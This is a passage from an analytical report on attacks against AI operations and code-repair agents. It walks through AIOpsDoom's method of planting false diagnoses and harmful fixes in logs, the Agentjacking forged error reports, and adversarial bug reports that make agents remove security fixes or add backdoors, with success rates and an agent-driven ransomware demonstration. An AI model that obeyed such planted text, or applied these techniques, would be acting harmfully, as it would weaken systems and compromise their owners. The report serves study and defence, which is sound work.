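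AWS pairs this with a case in which reversal is the right choice. A developer opens a port for remote login while debugging and forgets to close it. The file never allowed the port, so the drift-aware preview proposes to close it. In both examples someone changed the running system by hand, but for different reasons, and AWS leaves the person reviewing the preview to judge those reasons. Turning off drift correction would preserve emergency fixes but also leave the forgotten port open. Suspending correction only during an incident partly avoids this problem, provided someone remembers to do it.

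There is good evidence that the mechanism exists. Flux's documentation says that Flux will revert manual edits, and AWS presents its preview as a way to detect whether a deployment will undo changes made during incident response. The announcement of Flux's ignore rules describes an incident in which a record that no one had tampered with caused harm. The repository specified many more copies of a program than the autoscaler's minimum. At each check, Flux raised the number of copies, the cluster added a machine to hold them, and the autoscaler then removed the extra copies, leaving the machine idle. The cycle repeated until it became a SEV2, a high-severity incident.

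No attacker was involved in that incident, and neither Flux nor AWS describes one who profited from a reversed emergency fix.

### What a language model changes

When the written record has gaps, an agent built on a language model may look for the owner's intent in comments and commit messages, which a fixed-rule controller ignores. A comment such as "suppliers need this port at all times" could lead an agent to reopen the port even after someone has removed the setting. An attacker might find it easier to get a comment past a reviewer than a firewall change, because the reviewer may not expect a comment to change the system.

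The agent may also write the record that it or a controller later enforces. If it drafts new versions of the file, then

*D*′ = ω(*D*, *O*, *K*)

where *D*′ is the next desired state and ω is whatever procedure the agent uses to write it. A falsehood in *O* or *K* can now pass into *D*′. Once someone merges the draft, Flux will enforce it with no language model involved, and correcting the agent's original mistake will not remove it.

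Software without a language model can write to the record. In the process that Gonzalez and Acosta describe, an automated program detects new versions of an application's packaged image, and the pipeline then updates the configuration repository. Whoever can publish an image can therefore influence the desired state, which is one reason to restrict access to the image store, as Fermilab does. But this kind of program makes only a narrow change, typically to a version number. A language model could write a new firewall rule or permission, whose effect a reviewer has to understand.

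To corrupt configuration written by an AI assistant, an attacker has to influence what the assistant reads and then get the result past any reviewer. InstaTunnel describes a hypothetical attacker who has access to a developer's editor or prompt history and causes the assistant to hide a backdoor in a read-only permission. The sample code does not support this scenario well, because the supposed backdoor is a condition that limits the permission to users with a particular tag, and in AWS such a condition narrows access. The sample does grant too much access by allowing reads from every storage bucket, but an assistant could make that mistake without an attacker.

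The intrusions, vulnerabilities and demonstrations described above show that people can corrupt the records an AI repair agent would rely on, and that automated tools will act on them. None involved such an agent, so they leave open how often one would accept a corrupted record and whether it would notice problems that a fixed-rule controller cannot.

A repair agent might well notice some errors in the written desired state. If it found the tea shop's port closed at 22:00, it could see that an engineer had closed it eight minutes earlier, that an incident was open and that customer records had been leaving through that port. It could then leave the port closed, tell the engineer that the file still says "open", and draft the correction.

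An attacker could exploit the same judgement by opening a port and describing the change as an emergency measure in a ticket or chat message, hoping the agent will leave it open where Flux would have closed it. To tell an engineer's emergency change from an attacker's, the agent would need evidence that the attacker could not have written. An incident declared through a system that only staff can use would be better evidence than a sentence in a log.

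## False fixes planted in logs, metrics and traces

Anyone can add a few words to the tea shop's log by asking its website for a product that doesn't exist. AIOpsDoom, an attack tool that Pasquini and colleagues built to test repair agents, systematically searches for places where a public website records what visitors send. It inserts a false explanation and a harmful fix in those places, and causes enough errors to start the agent. The team published its full results at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in 2026.

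### How a visitor's words reach the agent

An attacker has more room to plant a message in the logs with a failed request than with a successful one. When a customer buys green tea, the shop can log a product number it already knows. When a request fails, engineers will want to see what the visitor sent, so programs often copy the input, such as a web address that leads nowhere or a username that matches no account, into the error record. *LogJack* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that debug cloud systems, describes the same route in Amazon's cloud, where an application that fails on a user's input typically logs that input as part of the error message.

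A log that records an attacker's text is working properly. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which presents an AI system for investigating intrusions, argues that cloud providers should record such text faithfully, even though every program that reads the log will then receive it. The paper recommends that anyone building such an AI system assume that an attacker can write part of the telemetry.

AIOpsDoom is related to traditional log injection, which disrupts the format of the log, for example by inserting control characters that make one entry look like two. Strict formatting prevents that attack, but AIOpsDoom places its message in the username field without changing the log's format, so a format check doesn't detect it.

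Logs are the best place to plant a false fix because they can hold whole sentences. Traces, which record a request's path through the parts of an application, may hold only the web address, where spaces and punctuation turn into codes. Metrics are mostly numbers, so a visitor can't write a sentence in an error count, but can raise it to give the agent a real anomaly that the false explanation appears to account for.

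The attacker doesn't know in advance which inputs the target records in its telemetry. AIOpsDoom therefore starts with a crawler, which browses the site and lists the requests that accept input. A fuzzer then sends malformed versions of those requests, with the attacker's message in place of the expected values. Most attempts may not be recorded, but the attack needs only one that the agent reads.

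### A false cause with a matching fix

The planted message has two parts, which Pasquini and colleagues call the lead and the body. The lead gives a cause for the errors, and the body gives a repair that would make sense if the lead were true. In their example, the lead is that the web server has poor support for current encryption, and the body is a recommendation to upgrade the server from a package source the attacker chose.

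The lead also has to fit the errors the agent is investigating. An explanation about encryption would be out of place if the only symptom were a full disk. The attacker can make them fit by choosing the errors and the explanation together. Ordinary scanning tools often reveal the name and version of a site's web server, so the message can also mention software the target runs.

In the worked example, an agent running on GPT-4o investigated a burst of errors in a social network application. It listed the available metrics, then read figures for network errors, dropped packets and memory use. At the fifth step it opened the web server's log, which contained a complete answer planted by the attacker. The agent looked at the traces and then recommended the attacker's repair, even though, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, there is no reason for a username field to contain repair advice when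 a request fails.

Their term "adversarial reward-hacking" describes an attacker exploiting a shortcut. A repair agent's goal is to report a cause and a fix, and any plausible pair technically meets that goal, whether or not it is true. The attacker plants such a pair where the agent will look.

One way to write the idea down is to let *V*(*a*) be how well a repair *a* seems to resolve the incident, given what the agent has read, and *c*(*a*) the work of finding and supporting it. An agent that favours the repair with the highest

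*V*(*a*) − *c*(*a*)

will favour a planted one, because it seems to resolve the incident and costs almost nothing to find. The real effect of the repair on the system's security appears nowhere in the expression.

### Errors as an alarm

Unlike most intruders, an attacker using AIOpsDoom often wants to set off alerts, because an alert can start the agent. If the agent starts when errors pass a threshold, the malformed requests that plant the message can also push the error count past it. If it starts when a user opens a ticket, an attacker who is allowed to open one can report a plausible fault and largely control when the agent runs. If it runs on a schedule, the attacker can plant the message and wait.

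The errors also make the lead more believable, because an agent that checks whether requests are failing will find that they are. The agent has no ready way to see that the person offering the explanation is causing the failures.

### The test

Pasquini and colleagues ran their trials in AIOpsLab, a benchmark that simulates IT operations. They used its three applications: SocialNet, a social network made of more than twenty services; AstronomyShop, an online shop; and HotelReservation, a booking system. All three were healthy, so the correct diagnosis in every trial was that somebody was sending malformed requests and the software needed no repair.

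The attacks targeted two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises the workflow and takes past failures into account. Both could read telemetry, run commands and submit a solution, in up to 35 actions per trial. Each design ran on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025).

The attacker wanted one of three fixes: a malicious package source, a downgrade or a weaker configuration. The researchers tested all 36 combinations of three applications, two agents, two models and the three fixes. They ran each combination five times on freshly installed machines, for 180 trials. An alert fired whenever the application recorded more than 100 failed requests within a minute.

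The attack succeeded in 90% of trials. The percentages below are from Pasquini and colleagues, and the trial counts are calculated from them.

| What varied | Setting | Attack success rate | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet | 97% | 58 of 60 |
| | AstronomyShop | 92% | 55 of 60 |
| | HotelReservation | 82% | 49 of 60 |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% | 82 of 90 |
| | Flash | 89% | 80 of 90 |
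| Model | GPT-4o | 96% | 86 of 90 |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% | 76 of 90 |
| Harmful fix | Downgrade | 93% | 56 of 60 |
| | Malicious package source | 88% | 53 of 60 |
| | Weaker configuration | 88% | 53 of 60 |

The paper's separate breakdown of failures gives a slightly different result. It lists 2 failures for SocialNet, 5 for AstronomyShop and 13 for HotelReservation, which leaves 160 successes, or 88.9%. The difference comes from two HotelReservation trials and is too small to affect any conclusion.

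HotelReservation was the hardest target because the attacker's text could enter only its traces, as part of a web address. Encoding the spaces and punctuation distorted the text so badly that agents often ignored it. AstronomyShop preserved the text in its records but produced so much other telemetry that in four of the five failed attacks it never reached the agent.

The amount of planted text mattered less than whether it was readable. AstronomyShop recorded the message about once for every 18 requests, and HotelReservation about four times as often, yet the attack worked better against AstronomyShop. Logging few visitor inputs is therefore weak evidence that a site is safe.

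The gap between the two models is 10 trials out of 90, which chance would rarely produce. Pasquini and colleagues think GPT-4.1 was better at noticing that the planted entries looked broken and contained out-of-place information. But even the pairing of GPT-4.1 with Flash accepted the harmful fix 82% of the time. They also suggest that downgrades worked best because they most resemble routine repairs, which may be true, but downgrades led the other two fixes by only three trials out of 60.

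In a smaller test without alerts, the researchers told the same pairing to inspect each system for problems, as an agent running on a schedule would. The attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials: four of five on SocialNet, four of five on AstronomyShop and three of five on HotelReservation. The paper's text and table disagree about which harmful fix this test used. The results show that the attack can work without an alert, but 15 trials are too few to tell whether the missing alert made it harder.

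### Why the agents accepted the answer

"Adversarial reward-hacking" is partly an interpretation. The agents received no reward during the trials, so the term describes how they seem to behave when completing a task. A simpler explanation is that the models give too much weight to any statement that fits the symptoms, whether or not it saves them work. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by planting two equally believable fixes, one easy to support and one laborious. A preference for the easy one would support the reward-hacking explanation. Pasquini and colleagues did not make this comparison.

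Another of their tests may help explain why a written answer was so attractive. They gave the Flash agent with GPT-4.1 real faults to work on, with no attacker present. It succeeded in half of 36 runs, but in none of the nine that asked it to analyse the cause. An agent this weak at diagnosis can gain a lot from a log entry that states the cause. A model that could work out the true cause could compare it with the planted one, so better diagnosis might improve resistance even without training against attacks.

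The attack may also have been easier because the applications were healthy. The agent's instructions led it to look for a fault, and the only one to find was the one the attacker described. On a busy system with real problems, the agent would have to weigh the planted explanation against true ones. It might reject the planted explanation, or find it more credible because it resembled a real failure.

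### What the 90% does and doesn't measure

Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether each recommendation matched the fix the attacker wanted. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of up to about 14%.

The trials stopped at the recommendation, so the 90% is not a rate of successful break-ins. Approval rules and network limits would lower the share of attacks that end in a breach, but the trials don't show by how much.

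The researchers tested benchmark applications with default settings in isolated environments. The defender in these tests did not know about the attack or adapt to it. The researchers added existing injection detectors, which missed most of the planted messages, but an operator who knew about AIOpsDoom would have other options. The researchers' own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces visitors' text with neutral labels before the agent reads it, and it stopped every attack in their tests.

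The version of AIOpsDoom in the trials also did not learn from earlier requests which inputs worked best, and each trial gave it only one campaign. A patient attacker with the same tool might succeed against these agents more than 90% of the time.

The figure may not hold for current agents, mainly because much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The improvement between the two suggests newer models would accept fewer planted fixes, but two models from one company are a poor basis for estimating how many fewer.

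*LogJack*, from April 2026, comes closest to repeating the experiment. It tests 42 planted messages across five categories of cloud log, three levels of difficulty and five goals. The agents it targets read logs to debug cloud systems and often have tools to run commands, so they resemble the agents in AIOpsLab.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026) tests whether text planted in security logs can make a model overlook an attack. It uses GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, to analyse 200 synthetic logs for each task, 60% of which record attacks. In the remediation task, the attacker succeeds if the model recommends doing nothing or advises against raising the alarm. That would leave an existing intrusion in place, whereas malicious remediation creates a new weakness.

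### From a recommendation to a wrecked system

*Escape from Pod 9* (Arrucha, 2026) shows a similar attack and its consequences. For the demonstration, Straiker, a company that sells protection for AI agents, built a website for a fictional coffee shop and gave an operations agent running on Amazon's Bedrock service permission to repair it without asking anyone.

The attacker sent one login request that was bound to fail. The username field held a forged health report in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used telemetry standard. The report contained a false alert that a monitoring component had stopped working, along with supporting figures and a repair plan. The agent read the report while reviewing failed logins, took the alert as genuine and carried out the plan, which installed a new program on the cluster. That program broke out of its container onto the host machine, encrypted the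 shop's files and replaced the website with a ransom demand.

The agent noticed the outage and tried to repair it by restarting the website repeatedly. Each time, the attacker's program detected the restored page and replaced it again. This went on for 20 minutes, until the program stopped as designed. By then the attacker controlled a machine underneath the ones the agent was repairing, so correct repairs no longer helped.

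Arrucha's account shows that a planted fix can lead all the way to serious damage, which AIOpsDoom's results did not show. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen, because Straiker reports a single demonstration with no success rate. By Arrucha's description, the agent found exactly what its prompt described, a failed login next to a report of a broken component, and followed its instructions to apply the remedy. An agent with a more open task might not have done so. The cluster also had no rule against programs with access to the host machine, and the agent had permission to create them. Arrucha blames these choices for the outcome, not Bedrock or the underlying model.

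### Forged error reports for coding agents

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes Agentjacking, which uses fake error reports to attack AI coding agents. Many companies use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their websites. Visitors' browsers send these reports, so the website's code has to contain the key for submitting them. Anyone can read the key and use it to report an error that never happened.

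The attacker's report includes a section that looks like Sentry's own advice on resolving the error. A developer later asks a coding agent such as Claude Code or Cursor to fix the errors logged in Sentry. The agent fetches the report through a connector, reads the false advice and runs the attacker's software on the developer's computer, where it can collect passwords and access keys.

Agentjacking works through error reports and shares AIOpsDoom's main idea, which is to offer a false fix to an agent that is already looking for one. AIOpsDoom aims to weaken the system under repair, while Agentjacking takes over the computer of the person who requested the repair. Agentjacking's false advice also looks less suspicious because it appears in Sentry, where a developer might expect to see advice about an error. AIOpsDoom puts its advice inside a username, where a careful reader would find it strange.

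Tenet Security says that more than 100 agents acted on forged errors in controlled testing, and that it confirmed execution at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. *Agentjacking* (Callahan, 2026) gives Tenet's success rate as 85%. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it. If these results are correct, the weakness was still present in widely used products in mid-2026. But Tenet sells security for AI agents, so the results need independent confirmation.

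Tenet also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed. This is best read as the number that could receive a forged report, because a successful attack also needs a developer who asks an agent to deal with the report and lets the agent run commands. CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

A follow-up by Tenet in August 2026, called Ghostjacking, added a second agent, Seer, which Sentry provides to analyse errors. SC Media reports that Seer read a forged error and included the attacker's "resolution" in its analysis as its own finding. The coding agent trusted that finding and ran the malicious software. A coding agent with a rule to distrust text from strangers could still fail here, because the advice appeared to come from Seer.

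### How low a success rate is low enough?

Suppose that better models reduce the chance of success to 5% per attempt. An attacker can try again, and with *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 5% and *n* = 50, this comes to 92%. Fourteen attempts are enough to give the attacker a better than even chance.

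Small tests can miss a rate this low. Pasquini and colleagues tested ten standard injection phrases and all of them failed, but the reported percentages fit a total of only 28 runs. If the phrases succeeded 5% of the time, 28 failures in a row would occur about one time in four. The result is good evidence that the standard phrases are far less effective than the tailored messages, but not that they are harmless to a system that anyone can attack repeatedly.

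The 92% figure depends on the attempts being independent, and repeated attempts on one system probably aren't. If a message fails because the log garbles it, or because the model has learned to distrust that kind of claim, it will tend to fail again for the same reason. Suppose half of all targets are immune and the attack works 10% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 5%, but 50 attempts succeed against only about half of the targets. The AIOpsDoom trials don't show whether repeated attempts are independent, because the researchers rebuilt each system before every trial and so measured only first attempts.

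An attacker can also change the message between attempts. In a laboratory test that SecurityWeek describes, Tenet had one AI agent devise an attack on another. The attacking agent used each refusal to work out what wording the target would accept, until the target carried out the attack. A public website doesn't send back its repair agent's reasoning, so this method wouldn't work directly against the tea shop. But an attacker with the same agent could practise on a private copy and send only the final version to the website. The first real attempt could then have a chance of success well above 5%.

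Repeated attempts also give the owner more chances to notice. Let *d* be the probability that a failed attempt leads somebody to stop the attacker for good. If the attacker keeps trying until one or the other happens, the chance of success is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 5%, the attacker wins about 10% of the time if *d* is 50%, about 34% if *d* is 10%, and about 84% if *d* is 1%. Reliably detecting failed attempts can therefore protect the owner even when the model is sometimes fooled.

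A high value of *d* is plausible for crude attacks. When the agent recognised a standard injection phrase as malicious, it also proposed countermeasures. But it recognised the tailored messages in only a few of the 180 trials. Even a correct warning helps only if it reaches someone who acts on it. Public websites receive so many malformed requests from automated scanners that an operator may block one network address and do nothing more.

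How visible the attack is depends on what starts the agent. If each attempt needs more than 100 errors to trigger an alert, fifty attempts would produce fifty alerts, all with odd explanations in the log. Straiker's attacker needed one failed login, because the agent was already reviewing failed logins. An agent that stores lessons from past investigations, as AWS's does, might become harder to fool once an operator has corrected it.

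An attacker who doesn't care which company they breach can avoid most of this by trying fifty companies once each. No single owner sees a pattern. Because the companies' systems differ, the outcomes are also closer to independent, unless all the companies use the same agent. With a 5% chance of success at each company, the attacker again has about a 92% chance of getting into at least one.

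## Bug reports that redefine correct behaviour

An attacker who plants text in the tea shop's log can weaken one shop. But the shop's website is built on software that many other sites use, and anyone can report a bug in that software. A program-repair agent rewrites source code in response to such reports, so one false report could put a weakness into every site that installs the next version.

### How a report becomes a patch

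On GitHub, a site where developers share and maintain code, users report a bug by opening an issue, a page with a description and comments. They usually describe what they did, what happened and what should have happened. They may add a traceback, the list of function calls that led to an error.

The agent turns the bug report into a patch, a set of edits to the code. *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2026) describes the usual steps. Filters may first check whether the report looks malicious and whether it suits automated repair. The agent then tries to reproduce the fault in an isolated copy of the project and writes a patch. If the patched code passes the project's automated tests, the system opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the patch. A person may review it, but some projects merge automatically once the tests pass.

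*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) traces this route through the code of SWE-agent, an open-source repair agent. The issue's text enters the model's message history, and the model's edits take effect through the command that applies the patch. In the case it investigates, hidden instructions in an issue led SWE-agent to delay a program's user interface by 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours.

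A false bug report can mislead a repair agent without containing hidden instructions, which would be ordinary prompt injection. A bug is a difference between what a program does and what it should do. The agent can learn what the program does by running it, but often only the report describes what it should do, so the report supplies *D*, the desired state. The project's tests also specify part of *D*, but only for behaviour that somebody thought to test.

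A human maintainer who receives a false bug report can reply that the program is working as intended and close the issue, but SWE-agent wrote a patch for every false report that Przymus and colleagues gave it. The way developers evaluate these agents may encourage this. SWE-bench, the main benchmark for program repair, consists of real issues that maintainers went on to fix, so refusing to write a patch never raises an agent's score.

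### A security fix reported as a defect

Django is a widely used framework for building websites. Its `strip_tags()` function removes HTML tags from text, and the tea shop might use it to clean up customer reviews. In 2025, Django's developers fixed a flaw in this function, catalogued as CVE-2025-32873. An attacker could submit text full of unfinished tags and make the function run so slowly that the site stopped responding. The function now refuses input if a tag is still open after 1,000 characters and that stretch of text contains at least 50 opening brackets.

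Przymus and colleagues had a language model write a bug report about this fix. In it, a supposed user complains that the new check rejects legitimate pages containing tags with long attributes. The user names the CVE and concedes that the check is good for security, but asks the developers to remove it and go back to simply stripping the tags. SWE-agent did so, deleting both the search pattern and the code that refused the input.

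The complaint misdescribes the check. The check lets through any tag without 50 opening brackets, and a tag with long attributes would rarely contain that many. An agent that ran the function on such a tag would have seen no error. But some legitimate input might trigger the check, and then running the code could not show whether the refusal was a bug. The developers had decided that refusing a few odd pages was acceptable if it kept sites online. The bug report describes those refusals as a defect, so an agent that fixes the supposed defect reverses the developers' decision.

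### The study of 51 reports

Przymus and colleagues repeated the attack on copies of five Python projects: Django, Flask, pip, requests and scikit-learn. They generated 51 false reports with Devstral, an open model small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. For most tactics, a program first collected relevant code and past changes from the project so that the report would fit the project. The target was SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. A security researcher and a penetration tester judged whether each patch did what the attacker wanted.

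| Tactic | Reports | Patches matching the attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Request work unrelated to the project | 5 | 5 |
| Request a realistic but pointless repair | 8 | 8 |
| Add test code that leaks secrets or contacts an outside server | 10 | 10 |
| Add insecure code to the program | 14 | 10 |
| Remove an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 |
| Total | 51 | 46 |

The attacker succeeded in 46 of 51 cases, or 90%, but 13 of those successes only wasted the project's time and money. Without the two tactics that aimed at waste, the attacker succeeded in 33 of 38 cases, or 87%. Ten of those 33 successes do their harm while the project tests the patch, and only if its test environment is poorly isolated. Excluding these as well, the attacker succeeded in 23 of 28 cases, or 82%, by getting a patch that weakens the program itself. The sample is small, and one method generated all the reports, so the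 rate for other projects and attackers could be quite different.

Przymus and colleagues found that the agent produced a plausible patch even when given a barely justified request to revert recent changes. They conclude that the agent relies on surface cues and does not check what the change means.

Removing a fix worked more often than adding insecure code, although the difference is only three reports. Removing a fix gives the attacker some advantages, since the old, vulnerable code is in the project's history, it once worked, and the request is for a simpler program. The project's tests are an obstacle because developers often add a test along with a security fix. Half of the 14 reversal patches failed the project's tests, and a project that enforces its tests would have stopped those patches.

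### Keeping the real bug

An attacker can avoid this obstacle by reporting a real bug. *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes SWExploit, a tool that adds a false requirement to a genuine issue. The agent fixes the bug, so the tests pass, but it also adds the weakness to meet the false requirement.

SWExploit first looks for a function that is involved in the real bug and could call the attacker's code. A language model then writes a false traceback in which the program fails because a helper function is missing. It also writes a requirement describing what the helper should do. The tool blends both into the original report. The dangerous part of the helper runs only on a specific input that the project's tests don't contain. If the agent leaves out the helper or never calls it, the tool revises the report and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

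Success now has two parts. Let *R* be the project's code, *i*\* the attacker's report and *A* the agent, so that the patch is *p* = *A*(*R*, *i*\*). The attack succeeds if

*T*(*R*, *p*) = 1 and *W*(*R*, *p*) = 1

where *T* is 1 if the patched program passes its tests, and *W* is 1 if the weakness is present and the program can reach it when it runs. Code that nothing calls is harmless, however insecure it looks.

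Chen and colleagues tested three agents with up to five models each on 300 repair tasks from a smaller version of SWE-bench. Their headline figure is that 91% of *correct* patches also contained the weakness. It comes from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which repaired only 11% of the bugs in that test. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 10% of all attempts produced a patch that was correct but contained the weakness. The same calculation for all 12 combinations of agent and model gives between 8% and 39%, with the highest figure for SWE-agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.

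Under attack, the simplest agent repaired 17% of the bugs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% with 3.7 Sonnet and 48% with 4 Sonnet. It added the weakness in 78%, 77% and 79% of patches, respectively. The newer models were about as likely to follow the false requirement, so their greater skill at repair helped the attacker.

The tool's creators also adapted Przymus and colleagues' method to the same tasks, and it added a reachable weakness in at most 7% of patches. The agent tended to write an insecure function and never call it. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the most successful of the original attacks on program code only had to remove something from the program, not add to it as the adapted attack did.

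Chen and colleagues identified most of these weaknesses by analysing the code without running it. When they ran the patched programs on inputs they wrote by hand, they triggered the weakness in 13% to 54% of patches, depending on the agent and model. They regard this as a minimum, since other inputs might have triggered the weakness in more patches.

### An attacker with one attempt

The attacker in SWExploit adjusts the bug report based on the agent's responses. Security researchers call this black-box access because the attacker can send inputs and see outputs but knows nothing about the system's internals. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 papers in *A Survey on Agentic Security* and found that most attacks on AI agents succeed with only this access. But filing ten versions of a bug report with a public project could alert its maintainers.

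Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, removed the repeated attempts. The attacker doesn't know which agent the project uses, writes one report and cannot revise it. The researchers, two of whom had worked on SWExploit, took 150 real repair tasks and wrote five false reports for each. The resulting benchmark, SWEADV, has 750 reports covering five kinds of weakness:

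- running commands that the attacker chooses
- loading stored data in a way that can execute code (unsafe deserialisation)
- writing files outside the intended folder (path traversal)
- tying up the program with expensive work (denial of service)
- protecting sensitive values with an outdated hash function, a formula that turns data into a short fingerprint.

They ran one agent on three models from 2025 and 2026.

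| Model | Real bug repaired | Weakness added and called | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

The average in the last column is 51.7%. In each row, multiplying the first two rates gives almost exactly the third, so whether the agent followed the false requirement had little to do with whether it repaired the bug. If that held for a model that repaired every bug and followed the false requirement at the same rate, the attack would succeed more than three-quarters of the time.

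The attacks also did little to hinder the repairs. GPT-5-Mini repaired 55.3% of the bugs when given the original reports, and more when given the false ones. Trad and colleagues suggest that the extra implementation detail in the false reports may have helped. A maintainer would therefore not see an unusual number of failed repairs.

The kind of weakness mattered less than one might expect. The highest rate was 64.0%, for MiniMax-M2.5 on weak hashing, which needs only a small helper function. The lowest rates the researchers highlight were for path traversal, at 44.7% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 40.0% for DeepSeek-R.

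### What the selection does to the figure

The reports in SWEADV are not first drafts. While building the benchmark, the researchers gave each draft to a stand-in agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept the draft if the stand-in added the weakness and called it, and otherwise had the draft rewritten. The 51.7% is therefore a conditional probability:

P(works on the target | worked on the stand-in)

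A draft that works on one agent is more likely to work on another, so the 51.7% success rate is probably higher than the rate for unselected drafts. If 60% of first drafts passed the rehearsal and the rest succeeded against the real target 20% of the time, first drafts as a whole would succeed about 39% of the time (0.6 × 51.7% + 0.4 × 20%). The 60% and 20% figures are invented to show how much the selection could matter.

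The selected figure may still be the better estimate of the danger because, as with planted log messages, an attacker can test bug reports privately and submit only the polished version. Here the attacker can even test them on a different agent from the target.

Trad and colleagues also tested SWExploit-style reports for 100 tasks against the same three models, and only 18.8% to 26.4% succeeded. That could mean that reports tuned to one agent are much less effective against another, which would conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that their reports transferred well between models. However, the later test did not exactly repeat the earlier one, because the published SWExploit files included the reports for only one kind of weakness and the researchers had to reconstruct those for the other four.

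Claude Opus 4.5 repaired the bug and added the weakness in 85.4% of the cases it received, but this rate can't be compared directly with the other models' rates. To save money, Trad and colleagues gave it only the 206 reports that had already fooled all three other models. It failed on about 176 of these, so its failure rate on the full benchmark of 750 reports would be at least 23%. The test doesn't show whether Opus 4.5 is easier or harder to fool than the other models, although Trad and colleagues cite its result to suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool.

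The meaning of "reachable" also limits what the 51.7% shows. In one example, the agent fixed a genuine issue with a calculation in Astropy, an astronomy library, but also added a helper that runs any command stored in a certain environment variable, a setting that a program receives from the computer it runs on. The benchmark's other weaknesses also take their input from environment variables. A website visitor normally can't set these, so an attacker would need some other access to the system to use the weaknesses. The researchers supplied the inputs themselves to confirm that the weaknesses could be activated. Their success condition is therefore easier to meet than the one for a full malicious remediation, which requires a state that the adversary knows how to exploit.

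### A deployed assistant that trusted the report over the code

These experiments used research agents on copied projects. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on a commercial product, a proprietary assistant that resolves GitHub issues. Their team at IBM Research ran the test in 2025 on a copy of the deployed system in an isolated environment.

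A project's maintainer starts the assistant by adding a tag to an issue. One group of agents finds the relevant code and recommends a fix in words. If the maintainer asks for edits, a second group writes them, and another model picks the best version. The attacker in this test could open issues and read the code but could not change anything, so the attack depended on a well-meaning maintainer adding the tag.

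The assistant compared the error messages and tracebacks in the issue with the project's code, without trying to reproduce the reported fault. When the two disagreed, it often treated the issue as correct. The team could therefore invent an error and direct the assistant to edit its working copy of the code until it matched the invented error. The assistant then based its recommendation on the altered copy. In the notation of the repair loop, the issue had replaced *O*, the observed state, as well as *D*.

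Eykholt and colleagues give no success rate, and the assistant ran on open models from 2025 or earlier. Their test is better evidence that the flaw had reached a professionally developed product than of how often an attack would work. It also supports the idea that an attacker could rehearse privately before approaching a more valuable project, since anyone could install the assistant on their own repository and it posted detailed replies even when an attack failed.

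### Compared with contributing malicious code

An attacker who wants to introduce a weakness into an open-source project could submit malicious code or file a false bug report. Przymus and colleagues argue that false reports are easier to mass-produce and attract less scrutiny.

The false bug reports in the study cost about $0.0003 each to generate, while processing one with the agent cost the project $0.87 on average, nearly 3,000 times as much. That ratio doesn't measure what an attacker saves by filing a report instead of contributing a malicious patch. The attacker could run the same agent to write the patch for roughly $0.87, which would hardly deter anyone. A false report mainly saves the attacker the work of producing a patch that fits the project, because the project's own agent does it.

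A difference in scrutiny is more plausible. Maintainers expect to inspect a stranger's code, whereas a bug report looks like a request for help. But the agent's patch still has to be merged, and if a maintainer reviews it as carefully as a stranger's code, most of the attacker's advantage disappears. The advantage is greatest in projects that merge the agent's work automatically or after a quick look. The reviewers and tools in these studies missed many of the bad patches.

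The attacker may benefit most from who appears to have written the change. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes two backdoors that reached a project's own repository. In 2021, intruders breached the server holding the code of PHP, a programming language for websites, and added malicious commits. In 2024, attackers infiltrated XZ Utils, a compression library, and hid a backdoor in its repository. Both groups needed write access, and their commits left a record in each project's history.

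An attacker can use a false bug report to get a project's own AI assistant to write exploitable code. When a maintainer assigns an issue to GitHub's Copilot agent, Copilot pushes the code and opens the pull request itself, as *Copilot or Coconspirator* explains. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) demonstrates an attack in which an outsider's issue leads Copilot to insert a backdoor. The outsider doesn't need permission to change the code, but a maintainer must assign the issue to Copilot.

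That maintainer may also take the blame. The developers of the assistant that IBM tested told Eykholt and colleagues that a user who tags an issue consents to everything the assistant then does. But the attacker can hide text in an issue so that the maintainer sees a harmless report while the assistant also reads the hidden text. An investigator can still trace the patch to the issue and the account that opened it, but Przymus and colleagues point out that attackers can create or buy false identities.

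## Poisoned runbooks, memories, advisories and training data

A log entry or a bug report usually affects one investigation. An attacker who wants to influence many repairs can instead corrupt a source that the agent consults repeatedly. A false runbook stays in use until someone corrects it, and a false memory can survive an attempt to delete it. A bad habit learned in training may last until the owner replaces the model.

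### Runbooks and past incidents

A large company can have more runbooks and incident reports than a model can usefully read during an outage. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this with a search program that picks a few relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. AIOps systems widely use this method, according to *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025).

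*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant of the same name that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes systems. Each of its runbooks has a list of keywords. When an alert arrives, ARGUS scores the runbooks by how much their keywords overlap with the alert's text, and gives the model the top three.

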